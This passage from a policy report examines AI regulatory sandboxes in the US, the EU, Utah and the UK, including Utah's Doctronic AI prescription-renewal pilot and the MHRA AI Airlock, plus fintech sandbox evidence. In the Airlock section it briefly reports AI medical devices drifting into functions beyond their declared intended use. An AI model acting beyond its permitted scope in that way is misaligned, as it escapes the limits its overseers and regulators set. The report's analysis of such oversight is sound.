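Under the bill, a company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have federal rules waived or modified for its AI product. The company would have to identify the rules and explain how it would manage the risks to health, safety and consumers. The agency responsible for each rule would review the request, but the company could appeal a rejection to the White House office. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total. Congress would receive regular reports on the waivers, which could help it decide which rules to change permanently.

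Ten years is a long time for an experiment, and a company that had built its business on a waiver would probably fight to keep it. The White House office also has a conflict of interest, because it helped write the administration's 2025 plan for promoting American AI, which called for regulatory sandboxes. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee, which Cruz chairs. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

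Suspending a rule can show whether people are worse off without it, but only if someone measures the harm and compares it with what happens to similar people whom the rule still protects. Otherwise, Congress would learn how many waivers companies wanted but little about the waivers' effects. A guidance sandbox protects the public better, but it mostly shows how firms can comply with a rule, not whether the rule is worth having.

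### The EU's sandboxes

The EU's AI Act defines an AI regulatory sandbox as a controlled framework that a competent authority sets up. Companies can use it to develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system for a limited time, under supervision and according to an agreed plan. Taking part is voluntary, and any kind of AI system may qualify, not just those the Act classes as high-risk.

The Act does not suspend any of its requirements for sandbox participants. Its main concession is on fines. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), authorities must not fine a firm for breaching the Act if it keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the system and gave guidance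 on it.

Relief from fines probably matters mainly for sandboxes that include tests in real-world conditions. Breaching the Act's high-risk requirements can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For small companies the lower figure is the limit, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000. But most of these duties do not yet bind a product still in development. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

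The firm remains fully liable to people it harms. If an older applicant missed out on a job because of a sandbox trial of the hiring tool, the applicant could still bring a claim under whatever discrimination or liability law applied. The authority also keeps its powers to correct or stop the firm. This division of risk is fair because the applicant never agreed to the arrangement between the firm and the regulator.

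#### Personal data and real-world tests

Testing for bias requires data about people. Article 59 of the Act lets a firm in a sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only for certain public-interest projects in areas such as health, the environment, energy, transport and public services. Ordinary private recruitment is not on the list. A public employer might qualify by showing that its project improves public administration, but the maker of a tool for private employers would need another legal basis for using old job applications.

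Article 60 covers real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox. The company must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company may generally treat the plan as approved, so a test can begin before any official has studied the plan. This doesn't apply in countries whose law does not allow approval by silence.

The other conditions are stricter. A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it explains why. Participants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time. Tests of police uses don't require consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but then neither the test nor its results may harm the people involved. The authority can inspect without warning, and the company must report serious incidents and the final outcome.

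It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An employer can easily ignore a score, but it can't easily take a job back from someone it has hired. The safest test of a hiring tool would therefore compare its scores with the choices of recruiters who hadn't seen them. This would show whether the tool marks down older candidates, but not how recruiters behave when they can see the scores.

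In 2026 the EU added Article 60a, which lets member states allow similar tests of AI in another group of products that have their own EU safety laws, such as cars and aircraft. Companies testing outside a sandbox get no exit report, but they must notify the authority of the results. Regulators can therefore gather evidence from more companies than their sandboxes have room for.

#### What happens to the findings

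Regulatory learning is an official aim of the EU's sandboxes under Article 57(9)(d), and one of the two routes the Act provides for it is the exit report. The Commission and the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, may read this report only if the firm agrees. The public may see it only if both the firm and the national authority agree. A firm whose hiring tool performed badly could therefore stop the national authority from sharing the most detailed account of the problem.

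The other route is an annual report from each authority to the Board and the AI Office. It must cover incidents and lessons learned and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act or to the more detailed rules under it. The authority must publish the report or a summary, and no firm can veto it. But a summary of a dozen trials may include only a general finding, such as "some systems showed differences between age groups", which would not help anyone improve a rule on testing.

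The Commission's draft would partly remedy this by letting authorities publish key findings from an exit report without the firm's agreement, as long as they left out confidential information. It would also presume that information was open to disclosure unless the sandbox plan specified otherwise. What authorities could publish would then depend largely on how much information the firm had marked as confidential at the start, before anyone knew the trial's results.

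### The position in December 2026

Member states were originally supposed to have at least one working sandbox by 2 August 2026. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by Deirdre Ahern, in which only Spain had a sandbox running. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans.

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the deadline for national sandboxes to 2 August 2027. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline from the European Parliament's research service, describes the Omnibus as a response to problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A country can also meet its obligation by joining another country's sandbox, if its own firms get equivalent access.

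The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox, and it sets no date for one. The sandbox would cover systems the office supervises, including products built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model. CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported in January that, under the original proposal, the sandbox was expected to operate from 2028. Small and medium-sized companies would have priority, which is a little odd because most firms that develop their own general-purpose models are large or very well funded.

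The Commission adopted the detailed rules for sandboxes, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026 and published them the next day, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law. According to the regulation's introductory part, authorities should consider how much a project would add to their knowledge of a sector and its technology, and a product that leaves a sandbox is not presumed to comply with the Act.

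Common rules are important because participation in one country's sandbox has the same legal effect throughout the EU. Marcelin warns that companies might choose the least demanding sandbox, and mutual recognition would make that more attractive. The regulation therefore requires authorities to use uniform criteria and, where they exist, templates from the European AI Board. Even with templates, a small authority may still lack the staff to examine a complicated system.

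In early December the member states also agreed on a Council recommendation covering all types of regulatory sandbox. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the recommendation calls for clear conditions of participation, a plan for bringing the product to market after the test, and procedures for stopping trials that fail or could cause harm. It also includes guidance on collecting and analysing the results. Unlike the AI Act's scheme, it explicitly allows for temporary exemptions from legal requirements.

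The recommendation, which the Commission proposed on 9 September, is not binding. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls it "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". A country could follow it by suspending one of its own rules for a firm, but could not use it to suspend the AI Act, which is binding EU law. The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for the proposal, according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government summary. That is understandable for a non-binding text, but it means governments agreed to encourage experiments without a formal study of what earlier ones had achieved.

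### The Spanish and German trials

In November 2023, seven months before the EU formally adopted the AI Act, the Spanish government issued a decree for a sandbox in which firms would try to comply with the proposed requirements. The results might have influenced the final negotiations if the trials had begun at once, but the sandbox did not open until 2025, when the Act was already law. It then admitted 12 high-risk systems.

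In December 2025 the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, used this experience to publish 16 guides to complying with the Act, on subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. European standards bodies had missed an April 2025 deadline for technical standards on high-risk systems, and then a later one in August 2025. EPRS reports that the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. From December 2025 until then, firms could consult the Spanish guides on what adequate human oversight involved, but had no European standard to follow.

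The guides show that a sandbox can produce useful guidance for firms that never took part. They are weaker evidence of how manageable the rules are for other firms, because all 12 participants had volunteered to prepare for a demanding law and may have been better organised than the average developer.

The German trial was smaller. In May 2025 Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse began a seven-month simulation of an AI Act sandbox. Two medical device companies took part for about five months. The authorities drew up a schedule for each company, met regularly to discuss what they were learning, and consulted professional associations and other sandboxes. At the end, each company received an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap.

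No technical testing took place. Both products were at an early stage, and neither company had test data it could lawfully use. Most of the work concerned the overlap between the AI Act, the EU's medical device rules and its data protection law. The Bundesnetzagentur's report recommends that, when selecting projects, authorities check for usable data and choose products that are advanced enough to test but that the company can still change.

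The companies mainly wanted to know what the law required of them, and confidentiality mattered greatly to them. They often hoped for more help than the authorities could give, since a sandbox does not provide legal advice. The report also suggests that regulators may need to admit larger, more experienced companies if they want to learn, even though the Act favours small ones.

Authorities still did not know how to use what one company had told them without giving its competitors an unfair advantage, how to share work with other sandboxes, or how to get their findings to lawmakers. The authorities that supervise the market often belong to a lower level of government than the one that makes the law, in this case the EU or the German federal government.

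The report calls the pilot "interesting and fruitful in all its dimensions", but this is the organisers' own assessment. The pilot involved two companies from a single industry and no tests, so it could show how to run a sandbox but not whether the AI Act's requirements make products safer. Knowing how to run one was still useful before the real sandboxes opened, and the authorities learned this at little risk to patients.

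### Can these sandboxes inform the rules?

The EU passed its main AI law before it had sandboxes for testing the requirements, so its regime is direct rule-making with some observation added afterwards.

The findings could also arrive well after the duties they concern take effect. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool applies on 2 August 2027, when the last national sandboxes are due to open, and waits the full three months for an answer. It then spends five months in the sandbox, like the companies in the German pilot, and gets its exit report two months later, the latest date the Commission's draft allowed. The report would therefore arrive in June 2028, six months after the duties for hiring tools begin to apply. The sandbox's first annual report would not be due until August 2028, the same month that the last of the Act's main requirements take effect.

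The Act requires high-risk systems to have suitable data and human oversight, but leaves most of the detail to standards and guidelines. Someone still has to decide, for example, how many older candidates a bias test should include, or how large a difference in scores is acceptable. These details may matter more to the firm running the test than the wording of the Act does. Most of the European standards were unfinished in December 2026, so lessons from Spain could still influence them.

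The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes the EU AI Act as a permanent "experimental infrastructure", in which reports from sandboxes and other sources feed into compliance, supervision and revision. On this view, the law is less stable than it looks because the EU expects to keep changing it. Collingridge recommended this approach for technologies whose effects nobody can foresee, but it is costly for companies that have paid to comply with an earlier version. The blog also acknowledges that much of this system is not yet operating, so it is too early to judge its effects.

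The Act's first major revision does not support the idea well. The EU amended the Act in 2026 mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. Trials of AI systems had little to do with the decision, since so few sandboxes existed.

Another weakness is how sandboxes select projects. According to the November regulation, participation should concentrate on issues where the law is uncertain. This will help regulators find unclear requirements, but they are less likely to find ones that are clear and mistaken. If the law plainly required a useless test or exempted a harmful product, there would be no uncertainty to resolve and so less reason to admit the project.

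Sandboxes could come before the rules for uses that the Act does not yet regulate strictly. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that prices life and health insurance, for example, but not car insurance. The Commission can add uses to the list without a new law if they are comparably risky. A sandbox that admitted a car insurance tool could therefore supply evidence before any high-risk duties applied to the tool. But the tool's maker may have little reason to join, because it has few duties under the Act to seek advice about and a trial might give the Commission a reason to impose more.

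## Two sandboxes meant to prepare new rules: Utah and the UK medicines regulator

The US state of Utah and the UK's medicines regulator opened their sandboxes before deciding how to regulate the products inside them. Utah has worked mostly on healthcare, and the British regulator works only on healthcare. Health rules tend to assume that a human professional makes the decisions and that a device stays the same after it goes on sale. Utah relaxes some rules while patients use the product, whereas the British regulator keeps its rules in force and examines how well they fit the product.

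### Utah's learning laboratory

In 2024 the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce, along with a research programme called the learning laboratory. The law gives the laboratory four purposes:

- to study the risks, benefits and policy implications of AI, so as to inform the state's rules
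- to encourage the responsible deployment of AI in Utah
- to evaluate, with AI companies, whether current and proposed rules work
- to produce findings and recommendations for new laws and regulations

The office lists the subjects it wants to study in a "learning agenda". It can study them through ordinary research or offer a company a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that temporarily adjusts how existing rules apply to one AI product. To qualify, the company must have the skill and money to run the trial, a plan for limiting the risks, and a product whose benefits to consumers may outweigh those risks. The trial must also be small and short enough for the risks involved.

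The office can grant this relief only if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs. In healthcare, that agency is usually the state's Division of Professional Licensing. Neither the office nor the agency can set aside federal law.

Before 30 November each year, the office reports its findings and agreements to a legislative committee and recommends legislation. Only the Legislature or the agency responsible for a rule can rewrite it, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. The office is therefore close to a textbook observation body, but its duty to encourage deployment gives it a reason to want its trials to succeed.

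The Legislature revised the scheme through HB 320, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May. Courts, public schools and universities, and local governments can now sign agreements too. A company that only wants to know how a law applies to its product can ask for a "joint interpretation agreement". The office can extend a 12-month trial twice instead of once, so a trial can last three years. Every agreement must also specify what the company tells consumers and what it reports for the office's audits.

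HB 320 also deleted two useful duties. The office no longer has to work with participants to set benchmarks and assess outcomes, or to consider how relevant a product is to the office's learning agenda when choosing participants. The office says it still approves the benchmarks in every agreement, but a future director could legally stop doing so, leaving the office with little to measure a trial against.

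### From a study of therapy to a chatbot law

Mental health was one of the office's first subjects. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the office and the Division of Professional Licensing studied how therapists use AI and released a guidance letter on patient welfare, data privacy and ethics. The office signed its first mitigation agreement on 2 December 2024 with ElizaChat, which develops a mental wellness app for teenagers.

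That agreement dealt with a problem in Utah's licensing law, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. A chatbot that discusses exam stress can end up providing something that looks like therapy. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company would have 30 days to correct such a lapse. In return, it had to meet data privacy standards and follow a safety protocol for passing severe cases to trusted adults.

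The Legislature passed HB 452, a law on mental health chatbots, in March 2025. Statutes do not cite their evidence, so we can only infer each provision's origin from its content and timing. Two provisions closely resemble the office's earlier work. One stops suppliers from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information and conversations, with limited exceptions. Both the study and the ElizaChat agreement had dealt with privacy. The other gives suppliers a defence under the licensing law if they file a detailed safety policy with the state and follow it. ElizaChat had accepted safety duties in return for some protection, and this provision makes that kind of arrangement available to every supplier.

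The study probably had less influence on the remaining provisions. HB 452 requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, but Utah's 2024 law already required a similar disclosure when people in regulated occupations used AI. The bill also restricts advertising inside the conversation and sets fines of up to $2,500 per violation. Lawmakers could have written these ordinary consumer protection measures without a learning laboratory.

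The provisions can owe little to results from the ElizaChat trial, because lawmakers passed the bill only three months after the agreement. The office contributed research and contract terms it had already negotiated with a company. These contributions were quick and useful, but they did not show whether a chatbot helps teenagers or recognises when they are in danger.

### The Doctronic pilot

Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant and sells video appointments with doctors, proposed to let its AI renew prescriptions. The company, the office and the Division signed the contract in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The state has published the signed text under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

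A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The AI compares the photograph with data from Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. The AI may not start a new medicine or change a dose. The contract limits it to about 190 drugs, which exclude controlled substances such as opioids.

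Utah law normally reserves these decisions for licensed professionals. The contract adjusts the law in three main ways:

- The Division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice over the renewals the contract covers.
- The AI satisfies several duties of telehealth providers if it follows the agreed procedures, and it does not have to give patients medical records.
- The Division will not discipline a doctor solely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled.

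Federal law, privacy law and a patient's right to sue stay in force. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes the licensing standards for the responsible professionals as "untouched". That description is hard to reconcile with the third adjustment, which relaxes those standards for doctors who let Doctronic use their names on its renewals.

The contract divides the trial into three phases:

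1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends the renewal and a doctor checks it afterwards.
3. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

It lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score for moving to the next one. The office's later agreement with Legion Health, another company that renews prescriptions, requires more than 98% agreement between doctors and the AI in the first phase and more than 99% in the second, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*.

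The office has also changed how Doctronic leaves the first phase. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. With nine groups, for example, doctors would check 2,250 renewals in advance. This is an improvement, because checking 250 blood pressure renewals would show little about how the AI handles antidepressants.

### Results so far

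About three months after the launch, the office published a status update in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which doctors disagreed with the AI and rated the risk in each as minor to moderate. An outside team tested the system by attacking it and found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits", because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

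In May the office released figures for the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72. The first doctor agreed with about 66 of these and wanted more information on the other 6. A second doctor reviewed those 6, leaving about 2 that neither doctor would have approved. The AI referred the other 28 requests to a doctor, who considered about 9 of the referrals overcautious.

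Doctronic's rate of agreement is therefore 91% after one review and 97% after two. The second review could only raise the rate, because the second doctor looked only at cases where the first had not agreed. If the office counted agreement in the same way for both companies, neither figure would meet Legion's 98% threshold.

The office told the state's medical board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI* slides). This is a reasonable standard, since doctors often differ about borderline cases. But the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The office has since started an independent evaluation.

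### Objections from doctors and others

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called in a letter for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, arguing that a renewal is a clinical decision in which a doctor checks whether the drug still works, whether the dose is right and whether new problems have appeared. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It is odd that nobody consulted the board beforehand, since the contract provided for sharing benchmark results with it.

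The office and the Division refused the next day, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said the pilot already met the normal standard of care because medical specialists had reviewed the plan and a doctor still checked every renewal. This was a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it did not address the board's objection to the later phases, when patients would receive some medicines before any doctor had looked at the case.

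The American College of Physicians, a professional body, objected specifically to renewals without a doctor's prior approval. It argued that high rates of agreement do not by themselves show that the AI is safe to use independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported suspension and warned that doctors under time pressure might approve whatever the AI recommended. This would raise the rate of agreement while weakening the doctors' scrutiny. The office could test for this by adding deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the doctors caught.

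Critics also asked who would be responsible if a patient was harmed. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet decided whether such a company bears the same responsibility as a doctor. But in its terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

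The office raised these terms itself in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May. It wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and exempt the pilot from the cap. The terms undermined the contract's promise that patients would keep their legal remedies, and the office should have found them before the launch rather than four months later.

Most of the memorandum deals with patients' medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not a kidney test result showing that one of them would be dangerous. The office conceded that this gap matters most for long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot treats. It considered making Doctronic obtain each patient's record or arrange a free video appointment, but decided to require only that Doctronic recommend these options and record why patients declined them.

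Its best argument was that a stricter rule would exclude many people who need the service, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It also pointed out that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions with little more information. Another argument was that the pilot would produce valuable data. But an observation body will always find more data valuable, so that argument could justify almost any small risk to patients.

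The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding stricter checks for several riskier drugs, such as blood thinners. Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. The medical board has formed a working group that reviews new proposals with the office.

### From one pilot to the next

Doctronic was still in its first phase after seven months. Its initial term ended in October 2026, and continuing past that date required a new decision from the office. Utah's pilot with Nolla Health, launched in September, gives an AI the harder task of issuing first prescriptions for acne creams. Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, they check prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, and after that they review a weekly sample.

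In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, a requirement Utah can't waive. If it does, a pilot could be legal under its state contract and still break federal law.

The new agreements are stricter than Doctronic's original one. For pilots that start treatment, the office requires at least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed safety stops before it lets checks follow the prescription. A severe injury or critical failure returns the system to full review by doctors. Companies may not broadly disclaim liability, and outside evaluators will examine each new proposal. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported the change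 in October.

So far, Utah has mainly learned from the prescription pilots how to write better pilot agreements. The office lists laws it has supported on subjects including chatbots, deepfakes and social media, but none changes who may authorise a prescription. The office is considering four models for permanent rules: AI working under a doctor's supervision, a licence for AI like a doctor's, evidence from structured clinical trials, and oversight throughout a system's life. Doctronic's later phases would be highly relevant to that choice because they would show what happens when doctors stop checking every case in advance.

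### The UK's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK, including software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. In April 2024 it began the AI Airlock, a sandbox for such software. According to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), the sandbox aims to test AI devices against current rules and find out where the rules may need to change. Participating companies receive no exemption from the rules and no approval for their products.

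The pilot phase ran until March 2025. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) presents four case studies, each about a product that raised a different question about how the existing rules apply to AI.

| Product | What it does | Question for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Lenus Stratify | Predicts which patients with a chronic lung disease will become seriously ill | How much must software explain about its predictions? |
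| Philips Radiology Reporting Assistant | Drafts the conclusion of a radiologist's report | How can a maker test generated text when several wordings may be correct? |
| SmartGuideline | Answers doctors' questions from official clinical guidelines | How can a maker detect and limit invented answers? |
| FAMOS | Monitors other AI products in use | How will anyone notice that a product has become less accurate? |

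Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox* reports that the pilot highlighted the need to keep monitoring products after they go on sale, both for changes in performance and for users who rely on them too much. Performance may drop, for example, when software trained on one hospital's patients is used at another.

In December 2024, before the Airlock pilot ended, ministers made regulations that tightened the monitoring duties for medical devices in Great Britain. These took effect in June 2025. The pilot therefore gave the policy some support after the fact but did not cause it.

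#### The second phase

Seven products took part in the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to spring 2026. The participants included Tortus, whose software takes notes during appointments, Panakeia, which estimates a tumour's biological features from tissue images, and Numan, an online clinic. This time the MHRA organised the work around three regulatory problems.

One was how to measure the performance of AI that analyses patients' samples. The NHS, Britain's public health service, describes the aim as finding robust, standardised measures. If one company reports how many cancers its software finds and another reports how many of its positive results are correct, hospitals and regulators can't tell from these figures which product is better.

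The second problem was how to regulate software that changes. A maker can write a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the updates it intends to make and how it will test them. It can then make those updates without a new assessment each time. One finding from the phase was that the limits in such a plan should be based on clinical relevance. For example, a fall in accuracy of one percentage point might be harmless in software that sorts routine scans but serious in software that rules out cancer.

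The third was how to stop a product from expanding beyond its intended use, the purpose declared by its maker, which largely determines which rules apply. A note-taking tool that starts suggesting diagnoses has become a different product, even if nobody intended the change. The trials showed that devices without adequate safeguards do start performing functions their makers never designed. This was probably the most useful finding, because an approval based on intended use offers little protection if the product doesn't stay within it. The phase also highlighted the need for adequate human oversight.

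MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* presents findings and recommends, among other things, new guidance on change control plans. The MHRA shared its findings and recommendations with the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which it had launched in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. According to MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), the commission had already begun to receive the pilot's findings, and the framework was due in 2026.

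Neither of the Airlock's reports is formal MHRA guidance. A company that followed their recommendations would still have to comply with the existing rules, including any the reports criticised. The Airlock's influence so far has come through advice to the commission, so its effect on device rules depends on what the MHRA and ministers do with the commission's advice.

The Airlock is due to have a third phase. The MHRA said in a press release that findings from the first two phases would inform its design. The commission's recommendations will probably influence it too.

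### Questions, publication and duties to respond

In Utah, companies largely determine what the office examines, because they apply when a rule stands in their way. The office had about 40 new proposals to assess when it presented its plans to the medical board. Applications help the state find rules that are too strict, but they don't show where rules are missing, since a company has no reason to apply if no rule restricts it. The office's own research can fill some of these gaps, as its work on mental health did, if assessing applications leaves enough time for it.

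The MHRA chose the problems for the Airlock's second phase and then worked on them with suitable products. This makes it easier to investigate problems companies might prefer to avoid, such as software that exceeds its declared purpose, although the products still come from volunteers.

Utah publishes more about individual decisions than the MHRA does. Anyone can read Doctronic's contract and drug list, the board's demand for suspension, the state's refusal and the office's criticism of the company. An outsider can therefore discover that a reassuring answer on the website doesn't match the contract. The office treats applications as protected records, according to its *Contact Us* page, so some material stays confidential. The MHRA's long programme and workshop reports are more useful to someone drafting device rules, because they connect each case to a gap in regulation and recommend a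 change.

Utah's law also creates a firmer link to rule-makers. The office must send its findings and proposed legislation to a named committee every year, though the Legislature doesn't have to vote on them. No statute imposes a similar duty on the Airlock. The MHRA's advantage is that it can issue guidance on its own authority, without waiting for a legislative session, but no law sets a deadline for it to accept or reject the Airlock's recommendations.

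The people best placed to spot a danger may have no power to act on it. Utah's medical board received a reply within a day, but it could only advise. The Division of Professional Licensing could have prevented the pilot by refusing to sign the contract, but once it had signed, the contract allowed only the office or Doctronic to end the pilot early.

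## What regulators can and cannot learn from sandbox trials

Supporters of regulatory sandboxes claim that they help participating firms, teach regulators something, and lead to better rules. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a start-up can raise money after a trial that taught the regulator nothing, and a regulator can learn a great deal and still leave a bad rule in place. Most of the evidence comes from finance, where the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries. The best measurements are of how sandboxes affect the firms that take part.

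### Benefits to firms

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studies financial technology ("fintech") firms in the sandbox of the FCA, the UK's financial regulator. The FCA admitted 118 of 375 applicants in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. After excluding large companies and firms with incomplete records, the study tracks the fundraising of 56 firms from 2014 to mid-2019.

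Comparing these firms with outsiders could be misleading, because the FCA chooses firms it considers innovative. Cornelli and colleagues therefore compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. In the two years after entry, a firm raised about 15% more capital than the later entrants, or roughly $700,000. Its chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, against an average of 6.1%.

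The second figure is easier to interpret. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms. A percentage calculated this way depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars.

As a check, Cornelli and colleagues matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms of similar age, industry and location that never entered the sandbox, and again found an increase of about 15%. They also found that 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of the firms that never entered.

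The researchers suggest that supervision reassures investors who know little about a firm. The effect on funding was larger for small and young firms and for foreign and first-time investors, and smaller where the chief executive already knew financial law. But the researchers also accept that investors may treat admission as an endorsement. The timing fits this second explanation, since funding rose sharply around the date of entry, when the six-month test had barely begun and had no results.

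*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) studied the same sandbox and found no such gain. It paired 38 participants with 38 similar start-ups. Participants raised money in 17.4% of quarters and the other start-ups in 12.8%. But participants raised money slightly more often before entry (19.6% of quarters) than afterwards (16.2%), which suggests that the sandbox attracted or selected stronger firms without making them stronger. A comparison of earlier and later entrants gave a similar result. Hellmann and his co-authors think the two studies may disagree partly because they adjust differently for firms' characteristics. With only 38 pairs, their study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

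Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, warn that a sandbox can be unfair to competitors outside it. Hellmann and colleagues found that after a start-up joined a sandbox, more new companies appeared in its industry within two or three quarters, and more of them raised money a year later. This suggests that participants don't simply take investors away from their rivals, although a promising industry might attract sandbox applicants and investors at the same time.

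*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry* (Goo and Heo, 2020) compared fintech investment in nine places that adopted sandboxes early, including the UK, Singapore and Australia, with investment in other competitive economies that had none. Investment grew after adoption. But governments often open a sandbox as part of a larger effort to support the industry, as the UK did, and nine places with a year or two of data each are too few to separate the sandbox's effect from the effects of other factors.

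None of this shows whether customers were better off, and Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to tell. Regulators often count what participating firms gained. South Korea's Financial Services Commission, for example, lists 380 new jobs at 38 firms and 136.4 billion won of venture capital for 16 firms among its sandbox's achievements. If the maker of the hiring tool raised money after a trial, that would show investors liked the company, but older applicants might be no better off.

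### When a trial is worth its cost

In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Allen, a law professor at American University, reviews the first decade of fintech sandboxes. She concludes that the available studies provide almost no evidence about whether regulation improved. She also argues that regulators can learn about new technology by talking to firms, without relaxing any rules.

The strongest support for this comes from Cambridge Judge Business School's *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), written with a United Nations working group from interviews with 40 regulators. Singapore's financial regulator gave guidance to 140 organisations in connection with its sandbox. Forty of them applied, and about 30 of those either withdrew or went ahead without needing the sandbox, so only about ten of the 140 needed a trial. At the time, sandboxes worldwide had supported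 about 100 firms, while one Dutch advice office had answered questions from about 600.

Trials also take a lot of staff time and money to organise. In one developing country, designing the sandbox had already taken 18 months before any firm had tested anything. The work included about six days each from 10 to 15 senior managers and a three-day workshop for 18 staff, which together took 114 to 144 working days. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had seriously underestimated the resources they would need. The World Bank found cost estimates ranging from $25,000 to $1 million. About a quarter of regulators had apparently opened a sandbox without first studying whether it was feasible or whether firms wanted one, and some may have done so mainly to keep up with other countries.

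Supporters can reasonably reply that the Singapore figures may also mean the regulator screened its applicants well and saved live trials for the cases that needed them. Allen quotes Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor who favours AI sandboxes, who argues that a regulator can quickly change the terms of a trial, whereas the EU took years to pass an AI Act first drafted before ChatGPT existed. Ringe adds that testing under supervision can reveal risks before a product reaches everyone.

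Regulators can answer some questions by meeting with a company, but others require a trial. In a meeting, the maker of a hiring tool can explain how the software calculates a score and which laws the company finds confusing. But the company doesn't know how often recruiters will overrule the score, which a trial with real recruiters could show.

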